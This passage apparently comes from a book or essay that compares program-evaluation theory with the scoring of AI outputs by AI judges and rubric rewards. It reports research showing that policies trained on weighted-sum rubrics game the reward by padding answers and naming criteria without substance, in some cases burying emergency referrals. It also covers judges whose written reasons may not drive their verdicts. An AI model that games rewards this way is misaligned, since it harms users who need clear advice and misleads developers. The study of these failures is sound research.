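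What counts as a good warrant depends on the field. Fournier, in *Reasoning in Evaluation*, treats this as part of working logic, the way a particular approach carries out the four general steps, including what it accepts as evidence and as a good reason. Nunns and colleagues point out that lawyers appeal to precedent, physical scientists to laws of nature, and artists to expert opinion. Owen, in *Evaluation fundamentals*, illustrates Fournier's logic with breakfast cereals. An evaluator concerned with nutrition compares them on fiber, fat, sugar and sodium, while one concerned with taste would have to eat them.

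AI judges need a working logic too, though the term doesn't seem to appear in research on them. To check whether a program works, a judge should run it. Checking a legal memo means finding out whether the cases it relies on are still good law, and checking medical advice means consulting clinical evidence. A prompt that only tells a judge to score "accuracy" leaves the kind of evidence up to the model. This may be one reason the models in Siro and colleagues' experiment agreed so little about the accuracy of biomedical summaries.

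Professional evaluators themselves often fail to supply warrants. Of the 28 New Zealand reports that Nunns and colleagues examined, 17 contained an argument and 13 of those had a warrant, stated or implied. Some of these warrants appealed to published research or to an expert. Three evaluations of programs for Māori communities relied on Māori principles and had Māori evaluators. Arens studied five reports that the *American Journal of Evaluation* had presented as exemplary and found that even these gave readers little idea how the evaluators drew their conclusions from the evidence. Gullickson and Meldrum (2025), in *Seeking positive deviants*, found that all 37 Australian education reports in their sample measured performance and 21 included warrants, but only five explicitly judged how good the program was.

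### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Evaluators want a sound argument as well as a correct verdict. *Jugement crédible en évaluation de programme* (Hurteau, Valois and Bossiroy, 2010) reports interviews with six experienced evaluators and clients about what makes a judgment credible. The conditions included a coherent argument, rigorous methods, good information and a range of viewpoints. Tests of AI judges usually score only the verdict, so a judge gets full marks for choosing the answer that people chose, regardless of its reasoning.

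Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested the reasons. They started from HelpSteer3, a collection in which experts compared two answers and explained their choice. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific reasons and dropped vague ones. The judge had to list five reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict. Another model then looked for matches between the two lists and gave each match a score from 0 to 1. No reason could match more than one on the other list, so a judge couldn't cover several human reasons with one broad remark. The result, which Wang and colleagues call rationale consistency, is

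rationale consistency = average of (total match score / number of human reasons)

In one example, a user wanted advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and a mention of playing in advance. The human expert preferred the second answer because the first left out the name, used hashtags and went over the limit, though the expert also noted that the second didn't mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 chose the second answer and identified three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose the second answer but identified none of them. Instead, it credited the answer for its emojis, its clear labels and a heading that gave the length as under 100 characters.

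The same contrast appeared across the whole test of 19 models. The verdicts of o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. Gemini 3 Flash also matched Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but did much worse on reasons. Even the best models found only about 40 percent of the reasons humans gave.

Wang and colleagues call this pattern deceptive alignment, a term that usually describes an AI system that behaves well to hide its real aims. o3-mini chose the right advertisement for bad reasons, but the results don't suggest that it hid anything.

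The measure seems fairly stable. Scores hardly changed when a different model did the matching, and the models ranked in much the same order on 207 creative-writing examples with different annotators.

### Training a judge on its reasons

Wang and colleagues also trained judges with GRPO, the method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Some judges earned a reward only for choosing the answer that people had chosen. For others, the reward was

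reward = reason score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 if the judge chose the right answer and 0 otherwise, so the judge gets no credit for good reasons when its verdict is wrong. The reason score is higher when the reasons that match human ones are near the top of the judge's list. For each matching reason, it takes the share of reasons up to and including that one that match, then adds these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. If people gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If only its fourth and fifth match, the score is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16.

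Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse:

| | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons found, general tasks | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Human reasons found, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it to the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

During training, both kinds of judge became about equally good at predicting which answer people had chosen, but the verdict-only judge checked the answers less. It made more vague statements, such as that one answer was more detailed, and pointed to specific errors less often.

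Training on reasons as well as verdicts improved the larger model's scores on new material. On JudgeBench, which requires careful reasoning, it scored 82.0 percent, compared with 75.7 percent after training on verdicts alone. On RM-Bench, which includes answers that differ in subtle ways or only look better, it scored 87.1 percent, compared with 84.9 percent. Wang and colleagues then used each judge to train a policy. On a test of creative writing, the policy scored 69.1 percent with the judge trained on reasons and 62.0 percent with the other. On a set of difficult prompts, the advantage was only two points, which may be due to chance.

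These results give developers a practical reason to care, as evaluators do, about the argument behind a verdict. A judge that picks the right advertisement because it has emojis will pick the wrong one when the worse advertisement has them. If that judge supplies the reward in training, the policy will learn to add emojis.

But rationale consistency measures whether a judge's reasons match people's, not whether they are good. A judge would get no credit for noticing a serious mistake that the experts overlooked. If annotators preferred the Monday answer because it was reassuring, a judge that gave the same reason would score highly. Predicting preferences has the same problem, but it is easier to fix here because the reasons are written down and a doctor can object to them. The method also needs people to write explanations, which costs more than asking them to choose.

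### What a written rationale can show

A reader can check much of what a judge writes. If a judge writes that an advertisement is over 100 characters, the reader can count them. The reader can also see whether the reasons contradict one another and whether they support the verdict. A vague rationale is a warning sign, because it gives no evidence that the judge checked anything.

The reader can't see whether those reasons produced the verdict. A language model may settle on a winner for some other reason and then write a plausible case for it. Asking for the reasons first, as Wang and colleagues did, doesn't rule this out, because the model may already favor one answer when it starts writing. They suspect this is why the verdict-only judge produced so much one-sided praise.

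In Wang and colleagues' training runs, the judge rewarded only for its verdicts stayed accurate as its reasons got worse, so it evidently didn't need good written reasons to choose correctly. They also trained a judge rewarded only for its reasons, which began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

Editing an answer and having the judge score it again can show what the verdict depends on. If a judge's stated reason for a low score is that the answer told the father to wait until Monday, then changing "Monday" to "today" should raise the score. If that edit barely changes the score but adding a kind opening sentence raises it, the stated reason wasn't the main one. The same test works on decision models and single-number reward models, which produce no reasons.

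Asking this of an AI judge may seem unfair, since people also reach conclusions by instinct and work out the argument afterward. A human evaluator who does so can still write a good report. If the evidence is accurate and the warrants hold, readers have good reason to accept the conclusion, however the evaluator first reached it. The same applies when a doctor reads an AI judge's argument about a single answer and finds it convincing.

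Training is different because usually nobody reads the judge's arguments, and the policy learns only from the scores. If a judge wrote sound arguments about emergency care but scored answers by how warm their opening sentences were, the policy would learn to write warmer openings.

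## Combining the criteria into one reward

Even if a judge gets every item on a rubric right, training needs a single number, so the developer has to choose how to combine the verdicts. The usual choice is a weighted sum. In the notation of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it is

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Each s is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Each w is that criterion's weight. A criterion that describes a fault, such as recommending a needless test, has a negative weight. A total below 0 counts as 0. Without negative weights, the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns.

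Suppose a rubric for the daughter's question gives 10 points for saying that her father should go to an emergency department today. Six minor items earn 3 points each: saying what to do if the symptoms return, asking her to write down when they started, listing possible causes, covering blood pressure, covering sleep, and reminding him to drink water. Answer A says he should go today and meets the first two minor items. Answer B says he can wait until Monday and meets all six.

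- Answer A: (10 + 3 + 3) / 28 = 0.57
- Answer B: (6 × 3) / 28 = 0.64

B wins even though the referral is worth more than three times as much as any other item on the list. Evaluators call this compensation, because B makes up for a serious failure with many small successes.

The developer could give the referral more weight. If its weight is w, A earns w + 6 points and B earns 18, so A wins once w is above 12. But an answer that contained only the referral would beat B only if w were above 18. The referral decides every comparison only if it outweighs all the minor items combined, which gets harder as rubrics grow. The medical rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* have around 30 criteria, and one critical item among 29 equal minor ones would need more than 29 times the weight of each.

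### Why evaluators distrust the weighted sum

Scriven calls the general version of this procedure numerical weight-and-sum. An evaluator might weight each criterion from 1 to 5, score performance on it from 1 to 10, multiply the two and add up the products. In his paper on checklists, Scriven mentions the method's "known invalidity" in passing. He accepts adding up scores in a decathlon, where the rules give all ten events equal weight, but few evaluations have rules that set the weights.

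One objection is that nobody can justify the weights. A college may be sure that teaching matters more than research when it hires, but it would struggle to show that teaching matters twice as much, rather than 50 percent more or three times as much. Scriven advises evaluators to keep the weights equal unless they have overwhelming evidence for unequal ones, to try a ratio of 1.5 before a ratio of 2, and almost never to go beyond 2. They should also test the weights on invented cases, where large differences in weight quickly lead to absurd results.

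Under this advice, weights can't fix the stroke rubric, because the largest weight an evaluator could defend for the referral is too small to make it decisive. Even if the referral is worth twice as much as a minor item, the maximum allowed, it earns only 6 of 24 points. A then scores 0.50 and B scores 0.75.

In a related complaint quoted by MacDonald, Jane Davidson says that numerical weights often produce a conclusion that seems wrong to the evaluation team, who are then tempted to keep "juggling the weights until the answer looks right". A developer who raised the referral's weight to 13 after seeing B win would be doing this. It is fine to learn from a bad result, and Scriven's invented cases serve the same purpose, but weights adjusted to produce a particular winner can't then justify choosing it.

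The sum also gives every point the same value, wherever it falls on the scale. Scriven observes that reaching a certain level on one criterion may matter a great deal, while further improvement matters no more than improvement on anything else. His Key Evaluation Checklist therefore lets evaluators mark "steps", the points on a scale where the weight changes. A rubric of yes-or-no items has no steps, so the thirtieth correct remark adds as much to the score as the first, although the daughter may have stopped reading by then.

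A weighted sum also takes no account of whether one criterion depends on another. A warning against driving himself to hospital is useful only if the father is going, but a weighted sum would give credit for it even in an answer that told him to stay at home. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes work by Lv and colleagues, who call this false credit propagation. Their remedy is to record which criteria are prerequisites for others and withhold credit when a prerequisite isn't met. Overlapping criteria also cause trouble, because a rubric that asks for blood pressure in one item and hypertension in another rewards the same sentence twice.

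### Bars, hurdles and qualitative ratings

A bar is a minimum on one criterion. An evaluand that falls below it fails, and high scores on other criteria can't compensate. Scriven's example is a job that requires fluent Spanish. A candidate who doesn't speak it fluently is rejected, and the employer can save time by checking Spanish first. If the stroke rubric has a bar on the referral, A keeps its 0.57 and B gets zero. The developer has to defend the claim that no number of minor items, such as reminders to drink water, can make up for a missing referral, but doesn't have to decide how many of them a referral is worth.

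Evaluators also use soft hurdles, a term that MacDonald takes from Davidson. With a soft hurdle, a poor result on one criterion limits the overall rating without reducing it to a fail. If an answer without the referral can score at most 0.3, B drops from 0.64 to 0.3. An answer with the referral alone scores 10/28, or 0.36, so every answer that sends the father to hospital still scores higher than every answer that doesn't. With a cap of 0.4, B would score higher than the answer with the referral alone.

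A holistic bar applies to the evaluand as a whole. Scriven describes a doctoral program that sets minimum test scores and grades but also requires a B average overall, to exclude applicants who barely meet every minimum. Clearing a high bar, by contrast, is enough for acceptance. Scriven's example is a university that would have hired Einstein for his research after 1905 without asking how well he taught. Someone who thinks an answer is good as long as it gets the father to hospital has set a high bar on the referral.

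Scriven and Davidson also developed a method that avoids multiplying weights by scores. BetterEvaluation's *Qualitative weight and sum* quotes their description from 2000. The evaluator labels each criterion as having high, moderate or minor value, and the evaluand can earn any rating up to that label, so even excellent performance on a minor criterion earns only a minor mark. On the stroke rubric, A would have one high mark and two minor ones, and B would have six minor marks. The labels don't establish how many minor marks equal a high one, so without a bar the evaluator would have to argue openly that A is better.

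Scriven often prefers a profile, which reports each criterion separately and so doesn't require deciding how important each is relative to the others. But he acknowledges that a profile doesn't identify the best option, and training needs a number for every answer. GRPO, for example, can't compare a group of answers without reducing them to one scale.

### What a policy learns from a weighted sum

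The stroke rubric shows that a weighted sum can give a worse answer a higher score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests whether models learn to exploit this weakness during training. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical prompts and rubrics from RubricHub, using GRPO for 300 steps with eight answers per prompt. An AI judge, Doubao-mini, checked the rubric items, and the reward was a weighted sum of its verdicts. The researchers ran each main configuration three times.

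The researchers scored the trained policies on two sets of HealthBench criteria, neither of which they had used in training. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation, and it resembles the reward the policy earned in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of 34 criteria on which physicians had reached a consensus. These measure whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular person, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

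The smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers retrained the smaller model and tested it during training, most of the drop came in the first 50 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8.

The trained policy's answers averaged 11,700 characters, about four times as long as before training. Told only "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in verbose text. In another case, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. This differs a little from answer B, which doesn't contain the right advice at all. The trained policy often included the right advice but put it where a frightened parent might not find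 it.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without saying anything useful about it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Adding a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion prohibited it.

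The formula explains the result. If pᵢ is the probability that the policy meets criterion i, the reward it can expect rises with pᵢ at the rate

wᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

for a criterion with a positive weight. This rate doesn't depend on how hard the criterion is to meet. A small model may need a lot of training to judge urgency reliably, but it can already write a reminder to drink water, so learning to add reminders is the quicker way to a higher reward.

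### Changing only how the criteria combine

Mahmoud and colleagues had seen a similar reversal and attributed it to what the rubrics left out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether adding up the verdicts was the cause by keeping every criterion word for word and changing only how the verdicts were combined. One version sorted the criteria into a few groups and awarded a group's points only if the answer met every criterion in it. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

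They also built a fuller system, ProRubric. Before training starts, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies, working out the cause and deciding what the patient should do next. It then rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves at that stage. Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that makes the answer fail the stage regardless of what else it contains. The judge gives one verdict per group, and the reward is

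reward = (total weight of the groups that the answer passes) / (total weight of all groups)

On the stroke rubric, the referral might be grouped with the items for saying what to do if the symptoms return and writing down when they started. That group is worth 16 points, and the other four minor items form a second group worth 12. Answer A passes the first group and scores 16/28, or 0.57. Answer B passes only the second and scores 12/28, or 0.43. This grouping reverses the order of the two answers without changing the weights.

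The table gives results for the smaller model after medical training, averaged over three runs except for the untrained model:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
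| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that appropriateness had lost, about a third. One-score judging recovered 10.7 and ProRubric 10.8. All three also had higher coverage than the weighted sum, so they didn't improve appropriateness by leaving out useful content. With the larger model, ProRubric reached 45.8 and one-score judging 47.6, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum.

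Changing the weights didn't help. The researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria, about one in seven of all criteria, and removed the points for formatting and duplicates. If the original weights were roughly equal, the critical criteria would still have had less than 40 percent of the points, well below the share needed to be decisive. The result therefore fits the arithmetic of the referral example, but it doesn't show what much larger weights would do.

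The evidence on length is less clear. The lower limit made answers 42 percent shorter without improving appropriateness much, and the researchers conclude that length isn't the cause. But at 6,800 characters, those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Stronger evidence comes from a test that capped answers at 2,048 tokens (word fragments). In that test, a judge given no rubric preferred ProRubric's policy to the weighted-sum policy in 83 percent of the medical pairs it decided.

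Another control added a penalty for drifting from the original model. A strong penalty brought the weighted-sum policy's appropriateness back to 49.3, but mostly by preventing the policy from learning, since coverage was only 28.4. Fine-tuning the original model on answers released by RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score, did better than training with any of the rewards. It raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched ProRubric on HealthBench's detailed criteria. A rubric score may be safer for choosing among six finished answers than as a target for hundreds of steps of optimization, though the result also depends on how good the released answers were. Fine-tuning also lowered the larger model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, by 12 points.

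### How much of the damage comes from the sum

These experiments are good evidence that adding up separate verdicts is part of the problem, but they don't show that it is most of the problem. Under every alternative in the table, the trained policy remained at least 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters. The researchers explain that ProRubric stops compensation within each group but not between groups, so extra material can still raise the reward.

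Another experiment suggests that the choice of criteria matters about as much as how they are combined. The researchers added one item to every medical rubric, on whether the answer addressed the question, stayed on topic and suited the person asking. With the ordinary weighted sum, this alone raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. ProRubric with the extra item reached 43.1. Some improvement was likely because the item covers almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria, but evidently an incomplete list of criteria and a bad way of combining them can both do harm.

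The table gives only limited support to bars in particular. One-score judging, which has no explicit bars, did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version of ProRubric that marked each group from 0 to 3. So the researchers don't claim that all-or-nothing scoring is best, only that no criterion earns points by itself in any of the alternatives. The reason one-score judging did so well is part of the wider case for holistic judgment.

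The outcome scores also come from models, since no clinician read the trained policies' answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both coverage and appropriateness. On answers that physicians had already marked, its agreement with them was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 among the physicians themselves. On complex cases, though, the figures were 0.45 and 0.57. A judge from the same family as the training judge measured much less harm, with appropriateness falling only from 78.0 to 69.8. GPT-5.6 Luna gave lower scores throughout but ranked the policies in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

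The judges disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved the model. They compared pairs of medical answers without using a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the model trained with ProRubric to the one with no rubric training in about two-thirds of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model in 80 percent. ProRubric was clearly a better reward than the weighted sum in this experiment, but a developer might still prefer the untrained model.

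### Where training did less harm

The researchers repeated the experiment in science, general dialogue and writing. Because the physicians' criteria apply only to medicine, they scored all four subjects on whether an answer dealt with the main request first, suited the user, left out padding and repetition, and separated what it could support from what was uncertain. The table shows how the smaller model's score changed, and how often two judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model to the weighted-sum policy, counting only the pairs they decided:

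| Subject | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred untrained | GPT-5.6 Luna preferred untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

In writing, both judges strongly preferred the trained policy. In science, they disagreed almost completely. The trained policy's science answers were more complete but less focused, and the extra content apparently outweighed the added length in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgments but not in GPT-5.6 Luna's.

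Part of the explanation may be how easily a policy can earn points. In medicine, naming an item without discussing it earned 32 percent as much as adding real content that nobody had asked for. In dialogue it earned 13 percent, and in writing and science the researchers couldn't distinguish the gain from zero. The science criteria require things like the derivation of a particular energy threshold, which a policy can't satisfy by mentioning energy. But this can't be the full explanation, because science still lost 11 points. Adding real content earned points in every subject, including writing, and the researchers don't know why writing improved anyway. With only four subjects, which differ in both their tasks and their rubrics, they couldn't separate the effects of the two.

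Some tasks mainly reward broad coverage. ResearchQA, for example, scores answers to scholarly questions by how much of the relevant material they contain, and ProRubric did slightly worse on it than the weighted sum. Across seven standard tests, ProRubric was ahead by 1.3 points on average with the smaller model.

### Equal weights with unequal effects

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's real influence depends on how the judge scores it as well as on its weight. The paper studies judges that return a continuous score, calculated from how much more probability the judge assigns to "Yes" than to "No" when asked whether an answer meets a criterion. A judge's scores may be extreme for some criteria and close to the middle for others.

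They define a criterion's reward gain as

gain = average score when answers meet the criterion − average score when they don't

and show that its effective weight is its assigned weight multiplied by its gain. Suppose three criteria have equal weights and gains of 20, 4 and 4. An answer that meets only the first has an advantage of 20 from it, while one that meets the other two has an advantage of 8. The answer that meets fewer criteria wins.

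The same thing happens with yes-or-no verdicts, where the gain is 1 minus the sum of the judge's two error rates. With the rates used earlier, 0.1 for missed criteria and 0.3 for undeserved credit, a referral weighted at 10 has an effective weight of 6. If the judge makes no mistakes about the reminder to drink water, the reminder keeps its full weight of 3, and the referral is worth only twice as much.

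Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain can make the ranking of answers worse. Fan and colleagues did this with a small judge, Mistral-7B, using the true labels to get the rescaling right. On a dataset called PointRubric, the share of answer groups in perfectly correct order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent. One reason is that a small gain often means the judge can barely detect whether an answer meets the criterion. Dividing by that gain enlarges the judge's random errors along with the signal.

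To see where the mistakes came from, they split the difference between two answers' rewards into three parts:

difference = (effect of meeting more criteria) + (effect of unequal gains) + (remaining errors)

The middle part can improve or worsen the ranking. The judge's scores ranked a pair correctly 99.0 percent of the time when the middle part favored the answer that met more criteria, and 86.4 percent of the time when it favored the other answer. Fan and colleagues therefore leave the gains unequal but limit extreme scores. For each group of answers, their method estimates a typical low score and a typical high score and cuts off anything beyond them, so that one extreme verdict can't outweigh several others. The method ranked answers better than the alternatives they tested, and it gave the best result on a writing test when used as a reward in GRPO.

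They define a correct ranking as one that puts the answer meeting more criteria first, so B should beat A by six criteria to three. The method makes the sum more accurate, which is useful if the criteria are interchangeable, but it doesn't address compensation.

### Vetoes and essential criteria

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts something close to an evaluator's bar into the reward itself. It trains models to answer questions about images, where one misread value on a chart can spoil an otherwise sensible response. Each question has a rubric whose items are essential, important, optional or pitfalls. The reward combines weighted partial credit for the first three kinds with separate credit for a correct final answer. A pitfall describes a likely mistake, such as mentioning an object that isn't in the picture. If the judge confirms that a response makes the mistake, the response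 loses its credit for both the rubric and the final answer.

A veto of this kind makes avoiding a particular fault a minimum requirement. For the stroke question, the pitfall might be "says or implies that it is safe to wait until Monday".

Tian and colleagues also combine the criteria later than ordinary GRPO does. Ordinary GRPO adds up each answer's rubric scores and then compares the totals, while their method compares the answers on each criterion separately and then adds the results. If only one answer in a group of eight meets a criterion, the method reinforces that answer seven times as strongly as it would reinforce each of seven answers that met it. A rare success therefore counts for more than a routine one, which partly offsets the incentive to collect easy points. Where possible, the method also credits only the text up to the sentence that satisfied the criterion, so that later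 padding doesn't share in the reward.

The resulting policy did better than one trained only on whether its final answers were right. That comparison tests the method as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the veto contributed.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide criteria into essential and additional ones, again for questions about images. They calculate a weighted sum, then set the reward to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two of them. Additional criteria can therefore raise the reward only if the answer passes this test. Repetitive text and mixed languages also reduce the reward to zero.

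Before applying this rule, they stretch the scores within each group of answers, because scores such as 0.90 and 0.98 would otherwise hardly differ. As a result, whether an answer passes can depend partly on the other answers in its group. Suppose the threshold for a satisfactory score is 0.5, and all the answers in a group score between 0.90 and 0.98 on two essential criteria. The formulas stretch this range to run from 0.5 to 1. An answer that scored 0.94 on both criteria now has 0.75 on both, which counts as partial satisfaction of two essentials, so it gets nothing. The same answer could have passed in a weaker group.

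On 15 tests of visual question answering, models trained with the method scored on average 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models trained on checkable final answers, depending on the training data. As with V-Rubrics, this result comes from several changes made together, including the rule about essentials and new ways of checking the criteria.

### What bars cost

Evaluators recommend bars but are wary of them. In the passage that BetterEvaluation quotes, Scriven and Davidson call the bar a "death card" for the thing being evaluated. They warn that employers sometimes set minimum requirements for a job, find that no candidate meets them all, and have to lower them.

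The equivalent in training is a policy that still rarely clears the bar. If it includes the referral in 5 percent of its answers, there is a 66 percent chance that a group of eight contains no referral at all. With a bar, all eight answers get zero, and the policy learns nothing from them under GRPO. Engineers call such a reward sparse. The weighted sum would have given the policy something to learn from, though it might have learned the wrong thing.

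Requiring several things at once makes this worse. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all the criteria into a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of answers had the same reward for every answer. Appropriateness didn't fall, but coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups, probably because the policy had less to learn from.

Grouping can also weaken the incentive it is supposed to protect. If the policy meets the criteria in a group independently of one another, the expected reward rises with the probability of meeting one of them at the rate

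(group's share of the total weight) × (probability of meeting all the others in the group)

In the stroke rubric, the referral's group has 16 of the 28 points. If the policy meets each of the other two items in the group 90 percent of the time, the rate for the referral is 0.46, up from 0.36 under the weighted sum. If it meets each only 30 percent of the time, the rate falls to 0.05, because an answer that adds the referral will usually still fail the group. For example, an answer that referred the father to hospital but didn't ask when the symptoms started would get no credit for the referral. A bar on the referral alone avoids this problem, because every answer that includes the referral keeps the points it has earned.

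Bars also magnify the effect of the judge's mistakes. If the judge overlooks the referral in answer A, the answer loses 10 of its 16 points under the weighted sum, but all 16 with a bar. If the judge wrongly fails a tenth of the criteria that answers meet, and its mistakes are independent, a faultless answer has a 10 percent chance of failing a rubric with one bar, 27 percent with three and 41 percent with five. This is a reason to use bars only for the few criteria where a failure should outweigh everything else in the answer.

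The opposite mistake may be more dangerous in training. Suppose the judge wrongly credits answer B with the referral, perhaps because B mentions an emergency department in another context. Without a bar, the mistake would raise B's score by 0.36, but with one it raises the score from 0 to a perfect 1.0. Training then gives a larger reward for wording that the judge mistakes for a referral.

A soft hurdle reduces both problems. With the cap of 0.3, answers that miss the referral can still earn different rewards, so the policy can learn from them, and a good answer that the judge wrongly fails keeps part of its reward. The partial-credit version of ProRubric suggests that a developer may not lose much by softening the rule. Checking the barred criteria more reliably would also help. Wherever they can, Yu and colleagues have a language model extract the relevant value from the answer without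 seeing the correct one, and an ordinary computer program then compares the two. That works for a date or a number on a chart, but a judge is still needed to decide whether an answer has really told a man to go to hospital today.

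## The case for holistic judgment

A doctor who reads the two answers about the stroke doesn't need weights or bars to see that the Monday answer is worse. Some evaluators trust holistic judgments like this more than any rule for combining criteria. Others think these judgments skip the step that most needs an argument, which is how to combine the criteria.

### Scriven and Stake

Scriven defended rules in a 1994 paper, "The Final Synthesis". In a passage MacDonald quotes, he complained that evaluators often don't justify how they combined their findings, and called this "the Achilles heel of the whole effort". Without that justification, the conclusion is just the evaluator's reaction to the evidence, and another evaluator might have reacted differently. Scriven wants a chain of reasoning that puts the conclusion beyond reasonable doubt, but the reasoning needn't involve arithmetic. BetterEvaluation's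 *The synthesis problem* outlines a 2000 talk in which he and Davidson illustrated synthesis with a numerical method and a qualitative one.

Stake, Migotsky and colleagues (1997) argue in *The evolving syntheses of program value* that people value things in the act of perceiving them, and they reject the idea that evaluation is basically a matter of applying criteria and standards. In their view, an evaluator who visits a classroom sees a good or bad lesson from the start and refines that impression by looking again. They also doubt that rules reduce bias, because bias can enter earlier, through the statements of need, the standards and the weights. For example, a developer who likes thorough answers might write a stroke rubric with six minor items, and the formula would then apply that taste to every answer.

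They agree with Scriven that an evaluation should end in a judgment of merit, and they applaud his effort to make that final step better reasoned. They would reach the judgment through what they call disciplined intuition, in which the evaluator forms a view early and then subjects it to systematic and demanding criticism. The evaluator also looks at the program through competing frameworks, such as its goals or the decisions that depend on it. Scriven's rules can be one of these frameworks, but only temporarily. A doctor might start with the feeling that the short answer is better, notice from a checklist that it doesn't warn the father against driving, and then go back to the whole answer to decide how much that matters.

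Stake and colleagues are right that writing down a weight doesn't make it fair, but a written weight is easier to challenge than an impression. Their safeguard is criticism, which works only if evaluators give reasons for their judgments, so in practice the two sides differ less than they seem to. Stake also acknowledges, in later work with Thomas Schwandt, that his approach works best when an evaluation team can take in the whole of what it is evaluating. A team can easily do that with one answer to a medical question, but not with the millions of answers that a policy generates.

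### Stopping at a profile

Other evaluators would rather not combine the results. Lee Cronbach, a psychologist who wrote on program evaluation, worried that a single conclusion oversimplifies a complex program, and suggested presenting the findings separately. Stake thinks that an overall grade such as A-minus misrepresents a program if it ignores the program's complexity. William Mehrens, a specialist in educational measurement, thinks the choice depends on the decision to be made, and that an overall verdict is probably unnecessary if the aim is to improve a program. Scriven thinks a verdict is needed even then, because people who want to improve something still need to know what the evidence shows overall. He makes an exception when the evaluator can't determine the relative weights or when a verdict would cause needless pain.

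A total score doesn't show which criteria account for the difference between two sets of essays. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) reanalyzes the marks that three Korean language and literature majors gave to six student essays and 24 AI essays. On a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria, the AI essays averaged 18.35 points more, but almost half of that lead, 8.19 points, came from spelling conventions and suitable register. All 72 ratings of the AI essays had full marks for spelling, and 70 had full marks for register. A teacher who saw only the totals wouldn't know this and might conclude that the AI systems had far better ideas.

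A profile is therefore useful for finding out what to fix. It can also settle a choice when one option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In most other cases, somebody has to decide which criteria matter more. An evaluator who stops at a profile leaves that decision to the reader, but during training there is no reader to make it.

### Sadler's objection to preset criteria

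Royce Sadler, an Australian scholar of university assessment, argues in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009) that criteria fixed in advance can't capture everything that goes into judging complex work, and can distort the grades. An essay may do well on each criterion and still be mediocre as a whole, or the reverse. Sometimes nobody thought to list the quality that makes an essay outstanding, or the fault that ruins it. Adding it to the criteria helps with that essay, but the next one may have a different quality or fault that isn't listed.

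When the dietitians who wrote criteria for Szymanski and colleagues read actual answers, they noticed that none mentioned allergens. They could hardly have been sure of catching every such gap beforehand. But adding criteria late is risky, because a marker who already likes or dislikes an essay can always find a criterion to justify the grade. Applying a new criterion to only one student's work would also be unfair.

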